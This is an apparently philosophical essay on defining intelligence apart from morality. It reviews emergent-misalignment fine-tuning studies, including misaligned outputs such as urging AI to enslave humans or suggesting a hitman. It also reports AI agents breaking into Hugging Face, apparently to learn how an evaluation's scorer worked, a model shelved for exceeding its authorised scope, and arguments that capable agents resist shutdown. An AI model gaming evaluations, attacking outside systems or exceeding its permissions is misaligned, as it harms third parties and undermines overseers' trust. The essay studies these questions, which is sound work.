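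These studies are mainly evidence about moral competence, since they measure how well a model's answers agree with what people judge right. Larger models predict text better, so they would be expected to get better at this too, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. The studies don't test whether a model would act on such judgements when it had something to gain by ignoring them, because it has nothing at stake when it chooses between two imaginary crashes.

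### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found a better test by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model extra training on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80 percent of the time.

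The model's answers also changed on subjects unrelated to code. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to judge the answers. About 20 percent were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

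Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. So the flaws alone don't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intention the answers seem to express. Someone who hides a flaw in a trusting customer's program is probably dishonest, but a teacher could write the same flaw for a lesson.

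More capable models were more susceptible. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50 percent in GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues also cite a follow-up study that found higher rates in larger models in two of the three families it tested. The same bad training spreads further in more capable models, perhaps because they are better at drawing general lessons from examples. This counts against the hope that ability protects good conduct, but it doesn't mean that capable models behave worse in ordinary use.

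To find out what happens to ability, Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on the same insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. They scored the answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, where 100 is the best conduct:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
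| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

They then tested the models on 228 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. None of the four showed a statistically detectable loss after training on insecure code. GPT-4o and Qwen3 did about 2.3 percentage points worse, which could be chance, and Qwen3.5 did better. With so few questions, the test could have missed a small loss. Answering exam questions is also only a small part of the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of situation. Still, conduct scores fell by 25 to 51 points, while MMLU scores hardly changed.

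The models did get worse at one thing, which was playing different characters. Costa and Vicente asked them to answer a questionnaire about morality, on a scale from 0 to 5, as each of 100 characters. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19 percent of its answers before fine-tuning, 73 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 48 percent after fine-tuning on secure code. All four models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly in the same role, though secure code caused most of this effect too. Costa and Vicente think that harmful training damages a model's ability to represent different characters. If so, conduct and ability aren't entirely independent, since understanding different kinds of people helps with many goals.

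The rates call for some caution. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that they depend on a handful of questions, on which model judges the answers and on where researchers set the cut-off. Some harmful answers may also come from a model that has become less competent, just as a doctor who recommends a dangerous dose may have forgotten his training rather than be malicious.

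To tell these apart, Domingues and colleagues assembled 3,202 test items on eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user's opinions. They measured ability separately and left out items too close to a model's training material. They then fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause misconduct. Models fine-tuned on harmless answers to the same questions showed almost no change, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the misconduct. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct could misbehave in very different ways.

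### What the spread suggests about values in models

Training a model to break a rule about code also worsens its conduct on other subjects. This suggests that good conduct on different subjects depends partly on something they share, because if the model's values were a list of separate rules, training it to break one should not affect the others.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers identified a direction, a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it works, that went with misconduct. The paper reports that adding this direction to a well-behaved model caused up to 50 percent of its answers to be misaligned, and that removing it from a misaligned model ended the misconduct.

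According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found nearly the same direction in models fine-tuned on different narrow subjects. They later argued that models learn general misconduct more easily than misconduct confined to one subject. That makes some sense, because a model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves decently has to learn both to give bad advice and to limit it to medicine.

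However, a model's values don't seem to change as a single unit either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. An experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also suggests that some values are partly separate from others. Researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on risky financial advice, after which its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 percent and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. When they then adjusted its internal activity towards honesty, the honesty score rose to 79.4 percent, but 24.2 percent of its answers were still misaligned.

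Nobody has settled why the effect spreads. Domingues and colleagues list several explanations, including that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character the model had already learned from earlier training data, and that the model learns the intention its training examples imply. Researchers have tested these explanations on different models and data, so it is hard to choose between them.

Whichever is right, these results give the separate-names proposal some support, because good conduct is consistent enough across subjects to be worth naming, and a model can lose much of it while keeping nearly all its knowledge. But the fine-tuned models are poor examples of immoral intelligence. Betley and colleagues describe the harm as diffuse and not directed at any goal. Hume's sensible knave would take care to hide his bad conduct, while a model that recommends a hitman in reply to an ordinary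 complaint about a marriage reveals its own immediately.

### Two events of 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face is closer to the knave's case, because OpenAI's agents seem to have had a purpose. They were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

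If METR is right, the agents skilfully pursued a fairly ordinary aim by means that wronged an outside company. That meets the psychopath argument's further condition that an agent's goals or means wrong other people. However, there is some doubt about how much the agents understood. The evaluation itself called for attacking computers, so some agents may have been confused about which targets were allowed. If an agent believed the company was an allowed target, it made a mistake rather than knowingly doing wrong.

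Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports"). OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release a capable model, but apparently decided that the model's ability was not sufficient grounds for releasing it.

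Staying within an authorised scope is closer to obedience than to morality, though. A clerk who discovers that her employer is robbing pensioners by opening files she isn't supposed to read has exceeded her authority, while a colleague who posts the fraudulent letters as instructed has stayed within his. The tests therefore give OpenAI good reason for caution but are weaker evidence about whether the model's conduct was immoral.

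### Good answers and good motives

Julia Haas and colleagues, in their 2026 roadmap for evaluating moral competence in language models, distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing those answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that answers well may only be imitating moral reasoning from its training data, so they want tests that can expose imitation. For example, an examiner could change whether a patient consented to an operation, and then change only the patient's name. Because only consent is morally relevant here, a morally competent model should change its answer only in the first case.

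A model that passed such tests might still lack moral motivation. The tests would show only that its answers depend on the right considerations. Madoff could probably have explained well why fraud is wrong, yet he committed it. To find out whether moral knowledge motivates a model, researchers have to observe what it does when doing wrong would serve its goals.

A model can also behave well on tests and badly elsewhere. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work in which Dubiński and colleagues tried several remedies for emergent misalignment, including further training on harmless material. The models then did well on general tests but still misbehaved when a question resembled their original training, so the general tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

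Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets a higher standard. He says a machine would have an ethics of its own only if it could work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them and revise them when it found inconsistencies. A model that avoids harm because its developers trained it to shows only "moral conformity". He compares Deep Blue with AlphaGo. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, most people attributed the win to fast calculation with rules that humans had supplied. AlphaGo found new moves in Go that professionals went on to study, and people began to say that it understood the game.

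Lu's standard seems too strict about where principles come from. Most people learned theirs from parents and teachers rather than working them out for themselves. A woman whose mother taught her not to hurt animals, and who refrains from kicking a dog because it would suffer, has moral motivation. Training could in theory do for a machine what her mother did for her, so the fact that developers instilled a value doesn't show that the machine lacks it.

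Others think it is a mistake to look for something behind good conduct. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who expected citizens to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. A party that respects the constitution only while it is weak, and plans to discard it once it wins, acts merely in accordance with it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that such people are a problem because they can't be relied on when circumstances change, and that what they feel while they comply is irrelevant. On this view, to act from a principle is to be disposed to follow it across the full range of circumstances, including when breaking it would benefit them.

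A machine could have that disposition without any feelings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use the term "normative competence" for the capacity to form judgements and limit one's actions in the light of moral norms, so it covers conduct as well as knowledge. They add that we can't prove our own motives are pure, so it would be unfair to demand such proof from machines. In some ways machines are easier to test than people, since one could put the same system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and see whether it respects the rules both times. They admit that a sophisticated system might realise it was being tested. They also think that the best current models already show considerable normative competence, though not yet the full capacity that Rawls had in mind.

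Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, asks only whether a system's behaviour reliably approximates what a moral person would do, and assumes that language models have no moral understanding. His main example is a self-driving public bus. This standard is sensible for deciding whether to allow the bus on the road, since passengers need it to brake for pedestrians whether or not it cares about them.

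Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have a good answer to anyone who insists on feelings, and their standard also excludes Hume's knave. But they allow the disposition to come from a separate part of the system that blocks forbidden actions. Suppose a swindler's secretary shreds every fraudulent letter he writes. The office never defrauds anyone, and a customer who knew about the secretary could safely deal with it, but the swindler is no better. A machine built like this could reliably follow moral norms without being morally integrated, because moral considerations would govern its means and not its goals. The difference would matter if the blocking part failed or didn't detect a new kind of fraud that the machine devised.

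By their standard, the Hugging Face incident is evidence against the agents involved, unless they had misunderstood what was allowed. Emergent misalignment is harder to judge, because fine-tuning changes the model itself and not just its circumstances. If a man becomes cruel after a brain injury, that doesn't show his earlier kindness was false. Likewise, GPT-4o's good conduct before it was fine-tuned on insecure code may have been as real as a machine's conduct can be. But Betley and colleagues note that companies commonly fine-tune models for narrow purposes, so a customer who trains a well-behaved model further may need to retest its conduct, even if it is as capable as before.

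## How to choose between the definitions

People who define intelligence differently can all accept that fine-tuning can ruin a model's conduct while leaving its knowledge almost intact. If they also agree about everything else, they may disagree only about what the word "intelligence" means.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when the two sides agree on the relevant facts and disagree only about the language for describing them. In his first example, taken from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The dispute is over whether the man has gone round the squirrel. He has been to the north, east, south and west of it, but never behind it. Once people notice that "go round" could mean either thing, they have nothing left to argue about.

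Some verbal disputes are still worth having. Chalmers points out that the meaning of a word can decide whether someone has broken a law or kept a contract, and that calling an act "torture" may change people's attitude to it. The meaning of "intelligence" matters to some extent for the same reasons, because the word is a term of praise and OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly wrote a definition of artificial general intelligence into their agreement.

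### Banning the word

Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word to test whether the two sides can still say what they disagree about. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may find that, without the word "planet", they agree about its size, orbit and everything else.

When a dispute is about what something is, Chalmers gives each side's definition a new word. Suppose one philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. With a separate word for each ability, they might agree about everything, or might still disagree about which ability moral responsibility requires.

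We can replace the word "intelligence" with two terms. "Prowess" is the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of situations, and "merit" is prowess combined with moral motivation. Everyone can then agree that a skilled swindler has prowess but no merit. Any remaining disagreement depends on who is arguing, since, as Chalmers notes, the same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real dispute between another.

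If someone claims only that the word "intelligent" means having merit, a defender of separate names can agree with her about every swindler and every machine and disagree only about the word. Morari and Bostrom, however, disagree about what a machine would do. Morari thinks a machine with enough prowess to reshape the world would not wreck it to make paperclips, and Bostrom thinks it might. They can state this disagreement without using the word "intelligence".

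Engineers might also still disagree about what to build. One may want to create highly capable machines first and work on their morals later, while another thinks nobody should build such machines without giving them morals from the start. This disagreement is important, but two people who define intelligence the same way could have it.

Disputes that use the new words may also be verbal. People might disagree about whether a machine with a separate part that blocks forbidden actions has moral motivation and therefore merit. Chalmers's remedy is to repeat the test and ban "moral motivation" too. The two sides may then agree about everything the machine would do with or without the blocking part.

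The test can't be repeated indefinitely, because people eventually run out of other words to use. Two people may disagree about whether it would be wrong for a machine to help a dying patient end her life. If they couldn't use "wrong", "good" or any other moral word, they might be unable to state their disagreement, even though it is real. Chalmers calls this "vocabulary exhaustion" and treats it as an exception to his test.

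*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers usually choose their words with care. The debate about intelligence and morality is merely verbal only for people who accept that an immoral agent could have any amount of prowess and still refuse to call that agent intelligent, and even they may have a good reason for refusing.

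### Arguing about how to use a word

Oscar and Callie taste the chili they are making for a party. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't, though they may agree completely about how it tastes. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, suggest that the two disagree about how to use the word "spicy". Each pushes for a standard by using the word in line with it, without mentioning standards. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, and its outcome can matter a great deal to the guests.

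They contrast the question of what Oscar and Callie should call spicy with a dispute about how people already use a word. A visitor asks what counts as tall in this country, and a local points at the physicist Richard Feynman and says, "Feynman is tall." If another local objects, the two can settle the matter by finding out how people there use "tall". Finding out how people use "spicy" would not settle Oscar and Callie's question.

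Two people who know all the facts about Madoff and speak good English may still disagree about whether he was intelligent or only cunning. The one who calls him cunning wants to keep "intelligent" as praise for people who deserve it. Plunkett and Sundell see a similarity between their view and a 1938 paper by the philosopher Charles Stevenson on "persuasive definitions", with which people try to change what a word applies to while keeping the approval or disapproval it expresses. An inclusive definition of intelligence would be a persuasive definition. People who define the word by goal achievement are also recommending a use for it, so this isn't a criticism. But the two sides can't settle their disagreement with a dictionary, and have to compare what would happen if people adopted each definition.

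In *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, a later summary of their work, Sundell and Plunkett say that even debates within philosophy are often negotiations of this kind. Marques objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such a negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real dispute about values. Her objection seems right in this case, because two people could agree to use "intelligent" only for prowess and still disagree about whether a swindler's prowess deserves any admiration.

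### Carnap's four criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a way to compare definitions without asking which one is correct. His method, explication, replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that is more useful in some theory. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, explains it with one of Carnap's examples. The everyday concept of a fish is good enough for a fishmonger, but biologists needed a more exact one. They replaced the everyday concept with one that Carnap called *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded aquatic animal with a backbone. This excludes whales, which many people used to call fish.

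Carnap judged a new concept by four criteria:

- Similarity: people can use it in place of the old concept in the contexts that matter.
- Exactness: its rules of use are more precise than those of the old concept.
- Fruitfulness: it lets people state many laws or generalisations.
- Simplicity: the concept and the laws that mention it are simple.

Each criterion is a matter of degree, and simplicity matters only when choosing between concepts that do well on the other three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* adds that Carnap didn't think the list was complete.

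The goal-achievement definition is closer to how people already use the word. Under it, they can still call an able swindler intelligent, and a good chess program intelligent at least at chess. The inclusive definition would exclude both. If Dorsch and Deroy are right that no present AI can be morally trustworthy, it would also imply that artificial intelligence doesn't exist yet. But Carnap allowed a new concept to reclassify even clear cases, as *piscis* does by excluding whales. A defender of the inclusive definition can therefore exclude swindlers if doing so brings a benefit elsewhere.

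Including morality is unlikely to make the definition of intelligence more exact. Even Legg and Hutter's formula can rank two agents differently depending on the programming language used to describe the environments. The inclusive definition inherits such problems and also needs a standard of morality. It does give a clearer answer in some cases. For example, a cruel man of doubtful ability is a borderline case of prowess, but he certainly lacks merit. However, there are probably many more people with clear ability and debatable morals, who are harder to classify under the inclusive definition.

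Fruitfulness matters most here, because it could justify departing from ordinary use. Researchers have found that larger language models tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements, and that training on insecure code causes more widespread misconduct in more capable models. Bostrom and Omohundro argue that capable agents with very different goals would all have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Stating or testing any of these claims requires a concept of ability that leaves morality out.

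The inclusive definition also supports some generalisations, such as "intelligent agents do not swindle pensioners". But nobody could use this generalisation to predict an agent's behaviour, because they would have to find out whether the agent swindles pensioners before calling it intelligent.

New evidence could change this. If Railton is right that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, prowess and moral motivation might usually come together. Merit would then be a useful category, much as "mammal" is useful because warm blood, lungs and milk go together. So far, the fine-tuning experiments suggest otherwise. Even if Railton is right, scientists would need a separate word for prowess to report that it usually comes with moral motivation.

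The goal-achievement definition is also simpler, though this adds little to the case for it because it already does better on the other three criteria. The other term in the separate-names proposal, "trustworthy AI", scores badly on similarity because officials already use it for a set of requirements that a machine without any values could meet.

Brun treats explication as a method for theoretical purposes and says that concepts can be redesigned for other purposes using other criteria. Carnap's criteria favour the goal-achievement definition for research. They don't show which definition is better for a newspaper or a parliament, where what people will conclude when they hear "intelligence" matters more.

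### "A superintelligent AI would be safe"

On the goal-achievement definition, the sentence "a superintelligent AI would be safe" is a prediction about very capable machines. It might be false, and people can look for evidence against it. On an inclusive definition, a machine that was willing to harm people for its own ends would not count as superintelligent, however capable it was. The sentence is then true by definition, or very nearly. (Häggström's example of a moral machine that converts everyone into pleasure shows that a moral AI might not be safe for human beings.)

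Suppose a laboratory is about to switch on a machine far more capable than any human. Its engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that the machine lacks moral motivation and would do terrible harm. If they define intelligence by goal achievement, they will say there is a 10 percent chance that this superintelligence is dangerous. If they use an inclusive definition, they will say a superintelligence can't be dangerous, but there is a 10 percent chance that this machine isn't superintelligent. The chance of terrible harm is 10 percent under both definitions.

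A shipowner could make it true that lifeboats never sink by refusing to call any boat that sinks a lifeboat, but passengers would still want to know whether the boats on their ship could sink. Similarly, defining intelligence to include morality would make every intelligent AI moral by definition, but people would still need to find out whether a particular AI system behaves morally.

Under the separate-names proposal, a similar sentence, "a trustworthy AI would be safe", is also nearly true by definition. It is less likely to mislead, because people who hear a machine called trustworthy may at least ask who checked that it is.

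### How people hear the word

All of this assumes that a definition can control what people infer from a word. The best evidence on this comes from Myers and Everett, who ran nine studies with a total of 3,895 participants. They preregistered the studies, meaning they recorded their plans in advance so that they couldn't later choose an analysis to get the result they wanted. Participants read short descriptions of a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI and rated the character on seven-point scales.

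In Study 1a, with 695 people, the description said that experts had found the character extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Intelligence broadly included reasoning, understanding the world and solving problems. Participants expected the more intelligent characters to be more moral. They also expected the more moral characters to be more intelligent, and this effect was slightly larger (partial eta squared of 0.15, against 0.11).

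Study 2a matters most for the separate-names proposal. Its participants read the goal-achievement definition and still rated the more intelligent characters higher on moral motivation.

In Study 2b, 362 people rated a character of low intelligence, then rated it again after a scientific breakthrough made it far more intelligent. Their ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 of a point for Tom and about 1.75 points for OmegaAI. They also trusted OmegaAI much more than before, but their trust in Tom hardly changed. One might expect the opposite, since people depend on one another and so have more reason than machines to use their intelligence to get along.

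Participants knew only one fact about each character, so they may have relied on it simply because they had nothing else to base their ratings on. This is less of a concern in Study 3, where participants rated directly how much a rise in intelligence would change each trait and could say that a trait would stay the same. On average, they expected moral motivation to increase by about 0.9 standard deviations for both the man and the machine.

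A harder problem is that these studies compared very high intelligence with very low. Participants may have thought that an agent needs some understanding before it can care about anyone. That would be reasonable, but it wouldn't mean they expected a superhuman machine to be kinder than an ordinary one. Two pilot studies, with 362 and 332 people, began instead with an AI comparable to current models, and participants again expected it to become more moral as it became more intelligent. However, Myers and Everett introduced the goal-achievement definition and the separate questions about motivation only in the later studies. Nobody has yet shown that people who have read that definition expect a superhuman AI to have better motives than a current one.

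The results on danger are mixed. In the five main studies, greater intelligence affected how dangerous the characters seemed as follows:

| Study | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | No effect | Less dangerous |
| 1b | Not less dangerous | More dangerous |
| 2a | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| 2b | Slightly less dangerous | More dangerous |
| 3 | More dangerous | More dangerous |

Even the slight decrease for OmegaAI in Study 2b is doubtful, because in a second analysis the data fitted no change about equally well. So people don't simply conclude that an intelligent machine is safe. Myers and Everett suggest that people make two opposing inferences, that a more intelligent agent could do more harm and that it is less likely to want to. In Study 3, participants expected OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These expectations are consistent, since someone may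 trust a trained guard dog more than a puppy and also think it could do more damage.

Nearly all the participants were British people who answered online. They read a few sentences about imaginary characters and didn't have to trust them with anything real, such as their savings. Study 3 suggests that people's trust depended more on the motives they attributed to a character than on the character's moral knowledge. If so, the mistake to worry about is inferring good motives from ability.

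### Moral advice from GPT-4

*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used real text from OpenAI's GPT-4. In an ordinary Turing test, judges try to tell a computer's answers from a person's. In this version, 286 American adults read ten pairs of short passages. Both passages in a pair explained why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. A university student had written one, and GPT-4 had written the other. The acts came from Aharoni's earlier research on moral and conventional rules, which included the 2012 study of prisoners.

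At first the participants didn't know that a computer was involved, and only seven of them guessed it. They compared the two passages in each pair on ten qualities. On average they judged GPT-4 to be more intelligent, fair, rational, trustworthy and virtuous, and a better person. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The overall effect was large by the usual statistical standard (r = −0.64, where a negative value means a preference for GPT-4) because most people preferred GPT-4, but their preference was usually slight. The median score was −1.4 on a scale from −10, for someone who preferred GPT-4 in every pair, to +10, for someone who always preferred the student.

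Aharoni and colleagues then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. This time 80.1 percent of participants were right more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed to pass for human, perhaps partly because its answers were better. Its passages were also longer, averaging 405 characters against 324 for the human ones, and most participants mentioned length and word choice as clues.

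The students were a fairly weak standard, though the researchers had picked the best answers from a class of 68. A philosopher or an experienced nurse might have done better. The passages also show only that GPT-4 could explain why an act was wrong, which is moral competence, whereas participants judged their author to be a better person.

When asked directly, the same participants thought it rather unlikely that a computer would ever surpass people in moral intelligence, and they weren't keen to ask a chatbot for moral advice. These general opinions were a poor guide to how they would respond to a well-written answer. A definition of intelligence might also have little effect on such responses, since the participants judged GPT-4's character from its prose without being told what "intelligent" means.

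### What this evidence means for the choice

Myers and Everett's results weaken the separate-names proposal, because participants still expected morality even when they had just read the goal-achievement definition. A newspaper reader who saw the definition once, years ago, is unlikely to be better at setting that expectation aside.

But the study tested only half of the proposal. Participants were not given a second term for moral systems or warned that a machine's intelligence does not show whether it is moral. A fairer test would be to tell some participants that a machine is "highly intelligent" and others that it is "highly intelligent, but nobody has checked whether it is trustworthy", and compare how much each group trusts it.

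The inclusive definition might make matters worse, because it would suggest that people are right to infer good motives from ability. This worry is plausible, but no experiment has tested it either.

The same results don't show that morality is part of what people mean by "intelligence", though a defender of the inclusive definition could use them to argue that it might be. People may expect intelligent agents to be moral, and moral agents to be intelligent, without treating either trait as part of the other's meaning. Most people expect a librarian to like books, for example, but nobody thinks that "a librarian who hates books" is a contradiction.

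Study 1a also gives some evidence against this reading. Immorality lowered people's judgments of Tom's intelligence more than their judgments of OmegaAI's. If being moral were simply part of being intelligent, we would expect immorality to lower both equally. The difference is easier to explain if people have different beliefs about immoral men and immoral machines, though "intelligent" might also mean something slightly different when they apply it to a machine.

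The participants in Study 2a may also have ignored the definition they had read. If so, their answers would show little about whether people expect morality to come with goal achievement. But they would suggest that people don't change what they mean by a word because a researcher asks them to. This is at least as bad for the inclusive definition, which would require a bigger change.

The expectation that more intelligent AI will be more moral has some basis, since today's more capable models do tend to agree better with human moral judgements. But Myers and Everett warn that people who credit this to intelligence rather than to developers' safety work may see less need to fund that work, which could help make the expectation wrong.

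On balance, the goal-achievement definition is better because it is more useful to researchers and doesn't make a machine sound safer than it is. But choosing it won't correct the public's mistake. A company announcing a more intelligent model could do more by publishing the results of its conduct tests alongside those of its ability tests, and by saying plainly when it has tested only ability.
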